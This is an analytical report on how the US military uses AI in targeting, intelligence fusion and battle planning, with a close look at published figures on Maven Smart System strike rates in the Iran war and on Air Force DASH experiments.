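Anthropic's Claude was the first of the most capable commercial models on the Pentagon's classified networks. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would offer Claude there, and the LLM functions in MSS then ran on it. Early in 2026 the Pentagon ordered Claude's removal after a contract dispute with Anthropic. *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* (Rozouvan and Barton, 2026) reports that a Marine colonel said on 20 March that the Corps would not use Claude in MSS. *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that by June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems.

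Accounts of when the military stopped using Claude differ. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in September that all the MSS and Palantir work had moved to other models "months ago", and that about 90 percent of classified work overall had moved (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Several sources told the BBC that the military was still using Claude in early October, including for operations against Iran (吳, 2026, *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具*, a Taiwanese report on the BBC's story). Both accounts could be true if the work still using Claude ran on systems other than MSS. The Pentagon has since confirmed that it no longer uses Anthropic's products.

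Michael said that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok "way faster" than both. His comments show that both replacements were in use on Maven by September. They are weak evidence that the replacements work better, because he was defending the switch and gave no test results. A fast answer helps a targeting officer only if it is correct, and users may like a model for its style.

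Michael also said that relying on a single model had been a mistake whatever happened with Anthropic. That seems right, since one model can fall behind or suffer an outage. Palantir says its software works with many models, but a former defence official told the BBC that these systems are not "plug and play". Users who have learned which questions Claude gets wrong will have to learn the new model's mistakes. The Pentagon should run the same questions through the old and new models and compare the errors before users rely on the replacement.

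### Warnings in two or three seconds

The clearest example of a benefit from fast data sharing comes from Air Force Special Operations Command. Its commander, Lieutenant General Michael Conley, described a warning tool to a Senate committee on 12 May 2026 (Seck, 2026, *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*). On the first day of Epic Fury, the American name for the war with Iran, commanders realised that MQ-9 Reaper drones and other aircraft were in danger. A small team then used AI tools to send them top secret intelligence about threats.

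Most of the delay had come from moving the intelligence, which took staff 20 to 30 minutes to get into a cockpit or a drone's ground control station. With the new tool, nine crew members used AI "bots" that converted the relevant data to the lower secret classification level and delivered it in two to three seconds. An aircraft flying at 300 kilometres an hour covers 250 metres in three seconds, but 100 to 150 kilometres in 20 to 30 minutes, which could take it well into the range of a missile battery.

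Conley said that the tool put humans "on the loop, instead of in the process the whole time". Nobody can read and judge each warning in two or three seconds, so the supervisors can only stop the flow or correct a warning after it arrives. That seems reasonable for this job, because a false warning makes a pilot take a detour, while a late one can lead to the loss of the aircraft. It would be harder to defend if crews used the same data to choose targets.

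"We have data that indicates that we've saved a lot of aircraft," Conley told the senators. Seck reports no figures from that data. Hostile fire had downed an F-15E fighter and an A-10 attack aircraft over Iran by then, but those losses don't show how many aircraft the warnings saved. The team also introduced the tool on the first day of the war, so there was no earlier period in the same war to compare against. The command could still check, for each warning, whether the threat was real, whether the crew changed course, and whether the old route would have taken them within its range.

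Conley's delivery times are more convincing than his claim about saved aircraft, because a computer can easily record when a message leaves and arrives. But the times still come from an official's statement, and it is unclear whether two to three seconds is an average or a best case. He also said that AI tools get intelligence from video and other sources to analysts in seconds, which used to take hours. None of these figures measures how many messages were correct.

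An exercise would be a good place to measure accuracy, since every vehicle can carry a GPS recorder. Testers could compare the fused map with the recorded positions and count missed vehicles, duplicates and reports attached to the wrong vehicle. They could also measure how much the fused map helps by comparing its users with a second group working without the software, as with the targeting cells.

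### The records behind the map

Live sensors can show that trucks have stopped outside a building, but analysts usually need a database to know what the building is. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) has kept such records in the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB) for more than 30 years. They cover foundational military intelligence, the government's term for information on other countries' forces and infrastructure. Staff do much of the upkeep by hand. The database was already "unable to meet current needs" in 2020, according to *Defense Intelligence* (2020), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

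In 2018 DIA began work on the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS) to replace its old database, and it has since added AI tools to it. The old database holds mostly static information, such as where a base is. Katherine Bukolt, who led the programme, told AFCEA, a military communications association, that MARS can also track how an opponent organises its forces in space. In 2024 the agency's chief information officer said that MARS was about to move to the Pentagon's secret network. MARS would let agencies draw on each other's data for a common picture, according to Executive Gov (2024).

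Defense One (2024) reported that a spokesman expected the project to be fully operational in 2026, about a year later than originally planned. Defense Daily's *DIA’s New Military Intelligence Platform Nearing Full Operational Capability* put the date in early 2026, when the old database would also close. It is unclear whether the new platform is fully operational yet or whether the old database has closed.

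GAO also found that DIA had not planned well enough to involve the people who use and contribute to the records. These people are often the first to notice a mistake. For example, an analyst might look up a barracks and find that the latest image shows a clinic. A modern database helps only if that analyst can easily report the error and someone is responsible for fixing it. DIA also uses commercial AI tools for everyday work. In War Room (2026), an Army War College podcast, DIA's chief AI officer, Major General Robert Kinney, describes them as helping analysts, not replacing them.

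### How a fused picture goes wrong

A map that refreshes every few seconds can still contain records that nobody has checked for ten years. If it uses similar symbols for a truck that a drone filmed a moment ago and a building that an analyst last examined in 2016, users may assume both records are current. Press reports attribute the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, partly to outdated intelligence. The map should show when someone last verified each record, which can be long before the software loaded it. It could also show old records in a different colour and prompt users to get a new image before using them for a strike.

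Counting one source twice makes weak evidence look strong. Suppose the chance that a truck is a launcher is 20 percent, or odds of 1 to 4, and that a report of a launcher is four times as likely if the truck is one than if it isn't. The first report raises the odds to 4 to 4, or 50 percent. A second, independent report raises them to 16 to 4, or 80 percent. But if the second report only repeats the first, the chance is still 50 percent, and software that treats the two as independent will show 80 percent. If it also counts a third report that repeats the first, it will show 94 percent.

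Copies of the same report can be hard to recognise. A drone crew reports a launcher, a brigade mentions it in a daily summary, and a liaison officer passes the summary to headquarters. An LLM that searches the files may then find what look like three separate reports, with different authors and dates. Two detectors that examine the same video are not fully independent either, since the same shadow may fool both. Software can avoid much of this double counting if every report is labelled with its original source. Secrecy makes this labelling harder, because lowering the classification of top secret intelligence often means removing details of where it came from.

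Corrections also don't always reach every system that needs them. An analyst may relabel a building as a clinic in one database while a copy in another still labels it a barracks. If the map uses the second database, its users won't see the correction, and a badly designed update may restore the old label in the first. Different classification levels can also delay corrections, since someone may have to clear a correction on the top secret network before it can move to the secret one. Restrictive data rules and duplicate projects hinder the Pentagon's wider plan to connect its command systems, according to a 2025 GAO report that CSIS summarises.

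LLM summaries can leave out the doubt in the original. For example, an analyst might write, "Possible launcher. Cloud covers part of the image. No second source." If the summary for the commander reads "There is a launcher in the northern valley," it is easier to read, but the commander can't tell that the analyst was unsure. The risk grows when one LLM summarises another's summary, because the second doesn't receive the original warning. Testers could measure this cheaply by giving a model several hundred reports with known caveats and counting how many appear in the summaries. They could repeat the test each time the Pentagon changes models.

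## How does AI help choose targets and weapons?

Software now helps the US military at nearly every step from spotting a possible target to assessing the damage after a strike, though a commander still approves the attack. Published figures suggest that a small staff can handle many more targets than before, but they don't measure how long the staff spent checking each target or how many targets were identified correctly.

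### One target, step by step

Suppose a drone films a missile launcher parked at the edge of an Iranian village, 150 metres from a clinic. Computer vision flags the launcher, and an analyst confirms the label. The current error rate of such labels is not public.

A targeting officer may then nominate the launcher, which means proposing it for attack. Klare writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) that commanders can have the Maven Smart System (MSS) list targets by type, such as missile batteries or radar stations, and rank them by strategic importance. The officer has to judge whether destroying this launcher would help the commander's plan. It is unclear how the software measures importance or how often officers overrule its ranking.

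Next, staff compare the nomination with other intelligence and with the no-strike list, which names places that forces must not attack. The MSS map outlines schools, hospitals and other no-strike zones in blue, according to the news item *Maven a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*. Software can instantly measure the distance from the launcher to the clinic, but an analyst still has to check whether the list is current, since a house in the village may have become a school last year. It is unclear whether MSS blocks a nomination inside a blue outline or only warns the user.

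A military lawyer normally advises on whether the launcher is a lawful target and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Staff therefore estimate how many people the blast could reach. MSS shows where civilians live, but it is unclear whether AI does any of the estimating. A computer can easily calculate the blast radius, but someone has to watch the clinic or ask a person who knows it to find out how many patients are there on a Tuesday morning.

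The software then proposes weapons. CSIS describes an algorithm that suggests and ranks the aircraft and other forces that could carry out a strike. For the launcher, a user might see these hypothetical options:

| Option | Time to strike | Warhead | Likely damage to the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket artillery | 4 minutes | Large | Broken walls and windows |
| Armed drone nearby | 6 minutes | Small | None |
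| Fighter jet | 15 minutes | Medium | Broken windows |

The rockets come first if the options are ranked by speed, and the drone comes first if the ranking accounts for the clinic. The user can pick either, but a tired user will often choose whichever is listed first. The Pentagon's demonstrations do not show how much weight, if any, the ranking gives to civilian harm.

MSS sends the request up the chain of command for approval. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for the research centre CSET of how the Army developed the system, describes the process without MSS as manual and prone to error, from collecting the data to granting permission. Katrina Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that people used to take part at six points in this process. Computers were replacing them at three of those points, and at one a person was becoming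 a supervisor. The commander still made the final decision to strike. Her count comes from reporting in 2023 and 2024, before the system included LLMs, so software may have taken over more of the work since.

After approval, MSS can send the target's details straight to the unit that will fire. Brigadier General John Cogbill of the 18th Airborne Corps told a conference that the Corps had first used its exercises to practise this digital handover, according to MeriTalk (2024). The Department of War reported that in a later exercise, a rocket artillery unit received targeting data through MSS while practising how to load its launcher onto a transport plane and deploy it. Because nobody has to retype the coordinates, the digital handover may remove a chance to notice that they are wrong.

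Finally, someone has to find out whether the launcher is destroyed. MSS stores these assessments, and Klare writes that it can review them and produce a new target list within minutes. Making the assessments takes longer. Ten days into the war with Iran, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said staff have to study imagery to see whether a strike destroyed something or only damaged it, according to *Secretary of War and CJCS, Air Force Gen. Dan Caine* (2026), Small Wars Journal's transcript of the briefing. If the new list comes out before they finish, it may include a launcher that is already destroyed and leave out one that can still fire.

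### Prepared targets and targets that appear during a battle

The steps before a strike can take months or minutes, depending on the target. A headquarters building does not move, so analysts can study it for a year, ask for new pictures, and choose an hour when few civilians are nearby. A mobile launcher, however, may drive away in ten minutes. The military calls targets like the launcher dynamic, meaning they are moving or were not chosen before the battle.

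For prepared targets, software can organize hundreds of files and match them to the aircraft available that day. For dynamic targets, it mainly saves minutes, which can determine whether the launcher fires. Manson said in her interview with Bateman that during Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Ukrainian forces sometimes acted within seconds of American staff finding something. She also said that in Iran, LLMs were speeding up the steps that lead to a decision, but were not finding the targets.

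The typical mistakes differ too. Staff may check a dynamic target too hastily, whereas they may check a prepared target thoroughly but strike it long after the facts have changed. The latter may have happened with the school in Minab, which had once been part of a military base.

The war in Iran involved both kinds of target. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the first strikes followed "months, and in some cases, years" of planning against this set of targets, according to Iran Watch's briefing transcript, *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2026). He added that long-range weapons had hit "hundreds of pre-planned targets" in the first two days. Defense One reported that the first day's target list included headquarters, missile sites, air defences and communications, many of which analysts could have studied in advance, as well as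 ships and submarines, which move. Manson thought that many of the targets struck later were moving and that some might not have been on any list before the war. The Pentagon does not appear to have published the number of targets of each kind.

### Twenty people in place of two thousand

Probasco is the source of the claim that about 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps matched a 2003 targeting cell of more than 2,000. The claim concerns Scarlet Dragon, the exercises in which the Corps developed MSS. Her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one development exercise. But she does not explain what "match" means or who measured it. The word could refer to targets per day, minutes per target or the share of shots that hit.

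The two staff numbers may also cover different jobs. Probasco counts roughly 20 people in the Corps's cell, but writes that the 2003 cell "benefitted from" its 2,000, who may have included people elsewhere gathering and sorting intelligence. The 20 also had outside help, since at least 21 companies, and possibly as many as 70, helped develop MSS, and company engineers worked beside the soldiers during exercises. Counting the helpers on both sides would probably shrink the hundredfold difference, though the Corps would likely still need far fewer people.

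The 2003 cell dealt with time-critical targets, so the claim is about speed against dynamic targets, not about preparing a long list before a war. Each round of exercises began with simulations and ended with units firing live rounds at practice targets. This is a good test of finding and hitting targets but a weaker test of estimating civilian harm, because no civilians live next to a practice target.

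### From 1,000 to 5,000 targets a day

LLMs may have increased output again. GZERO Media (2026), summarizing an interview with Manson, reports that MSS could process about 1,000 targets a day before LLMs and 5,000 with them. The summary does not identify who produced these figures. An anonymous official also described a fivefold gain in speed in Manson's book, so both claims may come from one source.

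"Process" is also vague. It might mean sorting 5,000 detections and throwing most of them away, drafting 5,000 nominations, or taking 5,000 targets all the way to a commander's approval, which are very different amounts of work. There is also no comparison between two similar teams with the same day's intelligence, only one of them using an LLM. Without one, readers can't tell whether the fivefold increase includes many targets that careful analysts would have rejected.

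### 13,000 targets in Iran

The strike totals have a clearer source, because Central Command (CENTCOM) counted them itself. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026), dated 6 April, gives more than 13,000 "targets struck" in the first 38 days. It lists types of target but doesn't define the term. According to Gulf News' *Day-and-night strikes hit 2,000 targets in Iran to crush IRGC*, a target could be a single missile battery, radar, bunker or launcher, or a whole installation. A base with ten bunkers might therefore count as one target or as ten.

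Klare reports that, according to the White House, the 13,000 targets included more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones. That leaves about 8,000 in other categories. The White House said every target was a legitimate military one, while the *New York Times* and other news media reported the destruction of civilian facilities.

CSIS gave no earlier number to support its claim of a tenfold increase on the first day. The useful comparison would be with the first day of an earlier air campaign, using the same definition of a target and allowing for differences in aircraft, weapons and preparation. Manson was more cautious than CSIS, telling Hendrix that the first-day total "doesn't have to be because of AI", although CENTCOM had told her that AI was speeding up its work.

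The pace over time also suggests that AI was only part of the explanation. In the counts below, the first day's figure comes from Caine's briefing and the third day's from Phillips (2026), *US unleashes Operation Epic Fury, strikes 1,700 Iran targets in 72 hours*. The rest come from three CENTCOM fact sheets, the earlier two of which are *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026) and *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 29 Days* (2026). Most of the totals are rounded minimums, so the daily rates are approximate.

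| Period | Additional targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Days 2–3 | 700 | 350 |
| Days 4–13 | 4,300 | 430 |
| Days 14–29 | 5,000 | 310 |
| Days 30–38 | 2,000 | 220 |

The first day was by far the busiest, as one would expect if staff had already prepared many of the targets and the aircraft and missiles were waiting. The pace then fell by more than half, even though MSS was still running and its users were gaining experience. This drop does not prove that the software contributed little, because the easiest targets were probably gone and the pace might have fallen further without it.

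Aircraft and weapons also limit the number of strikes. An air force without enough of them cannot strike 5,000 targets a day, even if a system can process that many. By day 29, CENTCOM had counted more than 11,000 combat flights and more than 11,000 targets, or roughly one target per flight. Some of those flights probably struck nothing, and ships and ground launchers also hit targets.

### How long would checking take?

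Suppose a reviewer needs 20 minutes per target to look at the original images, read the other reports, check the no-strike list and see whether the file is current. Reviewing 1,000 targets in a day would then take about 333 hours of work, which would require about 42 reviewers working eight-hour shifts.

| Targets per day | Hours of review | Posts filled around the clock | Reviewers on eight-hour shifts |
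|---|---|---|---|
| 342 (the average in Iran) | 114 | 5 | 14 |
| 1,000 | 333 | 14 | 42 |
| 5,000 | 1,667 | 69 | 208 |

These numbers are feasible for a military with more than 100,000 MSS users. Even with a second, independent review of every target, an average day in Iran would have required only about 28 reviewers in all. But these figures assume that each review takes 20 minutes. Checking an isolated radar station might take five minutes, while a building in a city might take a day. Reviewers also need the right training and access to secret sources, and some targets may have to wait for the one analyst who knows a particular district.

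Probasco reports that Army leaders hoped to use MSS to make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. If a cell of 20 people did nothing else, each decision would get an average of 72 seconds of one person's time. Someone can dismiss an obvious rock in two seconds, which leaves more time for difficult cases. But if each review took 20 minutes, 1,000 reviews an hour would require 333 people.

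We can't use the same calculation to show that reviewers had very little time on the first day in Iran, because we don't know when the reviews took place. Suppose staff had prepared 900 of the first 1,000 targets over the previous six months. That is about five new targets a day, so two people on eight-hour shifts could have kept up even if each review took two hours. The 100 dynamic targets would have needed about 33 hours of review at 20 minutes each, which is less than the 48 hours that two posts staffed around the clock would provide.

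Staff might instead have added hundreds of targets in the last week before the war, with only a glance at each. The number of strikes on the first day would have been the same. A high daily total shows that the military could carry out many strikes quickly, but not how long staff spent reviewing each target. Later in the war, as staff used up the prepared list, the daily totals probably became a better guide to the pace of review.

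### More time to judge, or less?

Supporters of MSS argue that it gives analysts more time to think, because they no longer have to spend nearly all their time gathering data, as Cukor said they once did. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands CENTCOM, said that AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. In the remarks that Klare quotes, Cooper was talking about sifting data so that leaders could make better decisions. Leaders could still spend an hour on a decision after AI had sifted the data in seconds.

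Critics reply that commanders will use the saved time to process more targets. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, said the military was using these systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible, and that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory (O'Connor 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). Nilza Amaral of the London think tank Chatham House worried that approval could become a "mere formality", according to Klare.

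A hypothetical example shows how both sides could be right. Without software, an analyst spends 15 minutes gathering data on each target and 5 minutes judging it, and so gets through 30 targets in a ten-hour shift. If software cuts the gathering to one minute, the analyst could spend 19 minutes judging each of 30 targets, or 5 minutes judging each of 100. If the commander wants 300 targets, the analyst has one minute to judge each.

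Handling over three times as many targets with no less judgment is a real gain, so higher output alone doesn't prove that checking has got worse. Whether it does depends on what commanders reward. Probasco reports that General Michael Kurilla, who commanded the 18th Airborne Corps and later CENTCOM, judged the team's progress by the efficiency of targeting instead of by software milestones. This helped the engineers build something useful. But if efficiency means targets per hour, an officer who stops to request another image will look slow.

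There is little evidence about what users do, and it is mixed. Soldiers in the Scarlet Dragon exercises switched off algorithms when they noticed that accuracy had dropped, as careful users should. But they were unusually well placed to notice, since they worked with the developers in 90-day cycles and could ask for a better version. Many people who have since received MSS accounts probably don't work closely with an engineer.

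Manson describes an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical at first, came to like the system, and then found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared (GZERO Media). He could see little of the machine's reasons for flagging them. Accepting most of the suggestions would be reasonable if nearly all of them were right, but someone who can't see the reasons has no good way to recognise the wrong ones. He is only one user, and it is unclear whether the targets were real or part of an exercise.

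MSS may already hold the data to settle much of this argument. People told Manson that the system tags every piece of data so that others can trace a decision afterwards. CENTCOM could use these records to calculate how long reviewers had each file open, how many original sources they looked at, and what share of nominations they rejected. Separate figures for prepared targets, dynamic targets and the busiest days would be especially useful. A file can stay open while nobody is reading it, so the times would be upper limits on how long people spent reviewing. But if the median were 30 seconds, it would be hard to argue that the software had given people more time to think.

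## Do military planners do better with AI?

AI tools can write short battle plans far faster than military staff, and in one Air Force experiment the best tool's plans were valid twice as often as people's. However, most published figures compare software working alone to people. We know much less about how well people plan with the software.

The figures come mainly from DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), a series of Air Force experiments that began in April 2025. In each one, companies and a team of military programmers spend about two weeks in an unclassified office in Las Vegas building software for one kind of decision. Air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a battle, try the software in simulations. The Air Force keeps the companies anonymous, so outsiders can't match a score to a product the military might buy.

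### One decision at a time

The Air Force divides command and control into 52 decisions, 13 of which belong to battle management, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*. The 2025 experiments covered three of those 13. Suppose a battle manager learns of an enemy missile battery on an island. The first decision is how to respond, for example by destroying it, jamming its radar or keeping aircraft away. If the battle manager wants to destroy it, the second decision is which weapon to use. The third is which course of action to choose, meaning a proposed plan for which forces do what and when. A bomber attacking the battery might need a tanker for refueling, another aircraft to jam the radar, and a route that avoids other batteries.

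DASH 1, in April 2025, dealt with the first decision. American and Canadian battle managers worked through a combat scenario with their usual tools, then a similar one with software from four companies and a military team. In the Air Force's own account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the work, said that people using the software made decisions seven times faster on average. The software also responded to more than twice as many problems as the people alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, with a similar error rate.

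The sevenfold gain is the most useful of these results because it describes people working with AI, while the other figures describe the software. But Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making 'seven-fold' in Air Force experiment* explains that the same staff did both runs and always started without AI. They had practised by the second run, and the second scenario may have been easier. Practice alone is unlikely to make people seven times faster, but it could account for some of the gain. The Air Force could have removed this problem by having half the crews start with the tools. Cannon also gave no figure for how often the people using AI made the right decision.

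### Ten plans in eight seconds

DASH 2, in July 2025, dealt with matching weapons to targets. Six companies and one military team built the software. Captain Steven Mohan, one of the battle managers, said at the event that a single strike may need weapons on two aircraft, an intelligence aircraft and a data link, and that finding them all is slow (DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*).

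Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force representative on the team that runs DASH, said that people made three plans in about 16 minutes, while the AI made ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated that the AI produced plans at 400 times the human rate.

A commander needs one good plan, so the wait for a set of plans matters more than the number produced per minute. That wait fell from 16 minutes to eight seconds, a 120-fold difference. Colonel John Ohlund, who had taken over from Cannon, gave a much lower figure, saying the machines made recommendations "sixteen-fold faster". One airman told DefenseScoop that the task had taken about 10 minutes without AI, not 16. The officials did not explain the gap, but they may have been timing different tools or different parts of the task.

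None of these figures clearly includes the time a person needs to check the plans. Suppose that 70 percent of the software's plans are valid and that a battle manager takes two minutes to check each one. The battle manager would check 1.4 plans on average to find a valid one, which takes about three minutes. That is still around five times faster than 16 minutes. Checking all ten plans would take 20 minutes, which is longer than people needed to write three plans from scratch.

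The problem grows with the number of options. Two of the companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem, which is more than anyone can read during a battle. The tools ranked their options, so the most useful measure would be how often the top one was valid, but the Air Force has not published that.

Officials also described the accuracy of the software's plans differently. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* called it "on par with human performance". A few days later, General Claude told reporters that the plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". Both descriptions could be right, because people make invalid plans too. If people and the software both had an error rate of 30 percent, about one of the people's three plans would be bad and three of the software's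 ten would be.

The kind of error matters as well, because some errors are harder to notice. General Claude's example was a plan that used a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather, which may prevent the sensor from detecting the target (The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*). Anyone would notice a plan that sent tanks on an air mission, but a battle manager would notice the wrong sensor only if he or she knew how that weapon finds its target and what the weather is like there. Several battle managers at DASH 2 said they had trouble working with the ships, satellites and cyber tools in the scenario, and one said he lacked the training to make full use of them. They would probably have missed some subtle errors in plans that used this equipment.

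General Claude blamed the errors on the two-week deadline, which left no time to build in "checks and balances". This is plausible, and some errors seem easy to fix. According to Ohlund, a single change to one company's algorithm would have raised its share of valid recommendations from about 70 percent to more than 90 percent. But this is an estimate, and a fix that works on one set of problems may not work on another.

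### 97 percent against 48 percent

The best-known result comes from DASH 3, in September 2025. Six companies and a military team built software that wrote whole courses of action, such as striking a distant target or moving aircraft away from a damaged base. Human planners from the United States, Canada and Britain took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and 48 percent of these were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97 percent of the best tool's plans were valid, according to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

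The first problem with this comparison is that it compares the best tool with people in general. The Air Force did not publish scores for the other tools or for the best human crew. Some of the winner's lead over the other tools may also have been luck. If six equally good tools each wrote 20 plans, and each plan had an 85 percent chance of being valid, there would be a roughly 70 percent chance that at least one tool would score 95 percent or more. Looking at the best tool makes sense because the military would want to buy that one, but the Air Force should test it again on new problems before relying on its score.

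Ohlund described several other limits in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers chose problems outside the planners' normal training, such as protecting a Navy ship that had broken down and was drifting. Most of the planners had experience only in air operations. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training who had never worked with electronic warfare. The planners also used unclassified substitutes for the networks and data they knew.

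The organisers also put the planners under stress. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, including spreadsheets on missiles and jammers, and then had an hour to solve the problems. People forgot or misremembered details, while the computer, Ohlund said, "does not forget."

Testing people under these conditions is fair, since a real war would also bring stress and unfamiliar problems, and the software hadn't seen the problems before either. But a real headquarters could give a question about jamming to an electronic warfare officer. The 48 percent figure measures how air battle managers did on problems that often belonged to other specialists, so it doesn't show that half of all military plans are invalid.

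Ohlund said the winning company had also put all the data into a consistent format, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. People did this work before the clock started, so the time of less than a minute doesn't include it. In a war, someone would have to repeat it whenever the data changed. The human planners might also have done better with a tidier briefing.

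Weather caused the DASH 2 error that General Claude described. The DASH 3 simulation could not fully include weather, so staff announced events such as an airfield closure by hand. Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations (false statements that an AI model makes up). That is encouraging, but a plan based only on true facts can still choose the wrong sensor for a cloudy day. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense reports how many plans the judges assessed, or whether the judges knew which ones came from software.

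These problems probably don't explain the whole gap, which is very large. The best tool was most likely better than these planners at this task under these conditions, and AI models have improved a great deal since September 2025. But writing courses of action is only one of the 13 battle management decisions, and Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'*, he said the experiments had "just grasped the edge" of generating courses of action.

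### Joining the steps together

In May 2026 the Air Force combined the three decisions in an experiment called MASH. Six companies and a military team again built the software, and members of the Space Force joined the battle managers. Each simulation used three programs from different companies, one for each decision. A fourth program, from the Air Force Research Laboratory, passed data between them, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*.

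Getting the programs to work together could let the Air Force replace one without rebuilding the others, but errors can also pass from one program to the next. A high score on one step is therefore not enough. If each of three programs is right 97 percent of the time and nobody corrects their mistakes, about 91 percent of the final plans will be right. With 13 such steps, the share falls to about 67 percent. These figures are only illustrations, because real errors may not be independent and people can catch some of them between steps.

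The main figure from MASH comes from one participant, Captain Adam Sochia. He said that a week earlier his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking, meaning one assigned problem, and that with the tool it could do five or six in that time, or about 10 minutes each (Henley, in *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint*). His account is valuable because it describes people working with AI, but his team had also had a week to practise. He called the tool's options accurate but gave no error rate. Ohlund said that data analysis was continuing and that early trends matched the previous experiments. The Air Force does not appear to have published the full results.

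In another two-week sprint in July 2026, companies and a military team built tools to recommend actions against targets and generate courses of action, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*. A Space Force member led the crew, which included Air Force battle managers. The scenarios were more realistic than a simple strike mission, and the rules of engagement, which govern when forces may attack, changed while the crew was working.

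The crew did some runs with the companies' tools and some without, and software measured each run as it happened. This is a good way to test whether people plan better with AI. Elizabeth Frost, who led the work for the Air Force Research Laboratory, said that a well-designed team of people and machines can free up an operator's mental capacity. But Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no figures for speed, accuracy or workload.

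### Slower kinds of planning

A headquarters may spend days planning a large operation. One early step is mission analysis, in which staff work out what their orders require, what forces they have and what the enemy is likely to do. *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Weist and Kepley, 2026) describes a trial of this step at the Army's Command and General Staff College. Fourteen students prepared a briefing mostly by hand, while two others prepared the same briefing using AI assistants they built from LLMs.

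The 14 students took about five hours, or about 70 person-hours in total. The two people using AI assistants took two hours, including an hour to set up the assistants, for a total of four person-hours. The AI briefing's problem and mission statements were clearer than the students', but it lacked maps and left out items such as risk assessments. Weist and Kepley rated it 60 percent equivalent to the human briefing, or 90 percent when they excluded the slides that relied on graphics.

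The saving in labour is impressive, even for such a small trial. The quality score is less useful because it measures how closely the AI briefing matched the human one, so a better idea that the 14 students had missed would not raise it. Weist and Kepley don't mention any independent judges. The assistants ran on models similar to GPT-4.1, which are now old, and a repeat of the trial with newer models would probably produce a better briefing.

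The Pentagon's largest public project of this kind is Thunderforge. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, chose Scale AI to lead it, with Anduril and Microsoft as partners (Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* (2025)). The software drafts operations plans, plays out courses of action in automated wargames and compares their risks, according to DefenseScoop (2025). Its first users were the commands responsible for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. The Indo-Pacific command planned to use it in Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff face a simulated enemy (Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise*).

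Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a sponsored page advertising the company's eBook, claims that AI agents can cut planning time by 36 percent. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which repeats publicity for the eBook, describes a narrower result, in which teams completed mission analysis 36 percent faster than control groups, with output of equal or higher quality. It attributes the test to an unnamed "leading defense research organization."

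If the narrower description is correct, the saving applies only to mission analysis, which is one step of planning. If a plan took 40 hours and mission analysis accounted for 10 of them, a 36 percent cut to that step would save 3.6 hours, or 9 percent of the total. A gain of that size would still be worth having, and it is easy to believe. The test also seems to have made the right comparison, between people using AI and people working without it. But the claim still comes from the vendor, and outsiders can't assess it without knowing who ran the test, how many teams took part and how the judges scored quality.

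### People with AI, or AI alone?

No published result from these trials compares people alone, AI alone and people with AI on the same task using the same accuracy measure.

| Trial | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | Baseline | Three times as many valid solutions | Decisions seven times faster |
| DASH 2 | 3 plans in 16 minutes | 10 plans in 8 seconds | No figures |
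| DASH 3 | 48% valid | 97% valid (best tool) | No figures |
| MASH | 1 tasking in 50–60 minutes | No figures | 5 or 6 taskings in that time (one captain's account) |
| July 2026 sprint | No figures | No figures | No figures |
| Army staff college | 14 students, 5 hours | No figures | 2 students, 2 hours |
| Scale AI's claim | Control groups | No figures | 36% faster |

The last column has several figures for speed but no error rate. The Air Force probably has the data to calculate one. The Department of War says the final demonstrations in DASH 2 compared people working without the software to people using it, and measured quality as well as speed. But the quality figures it released describe only the software.

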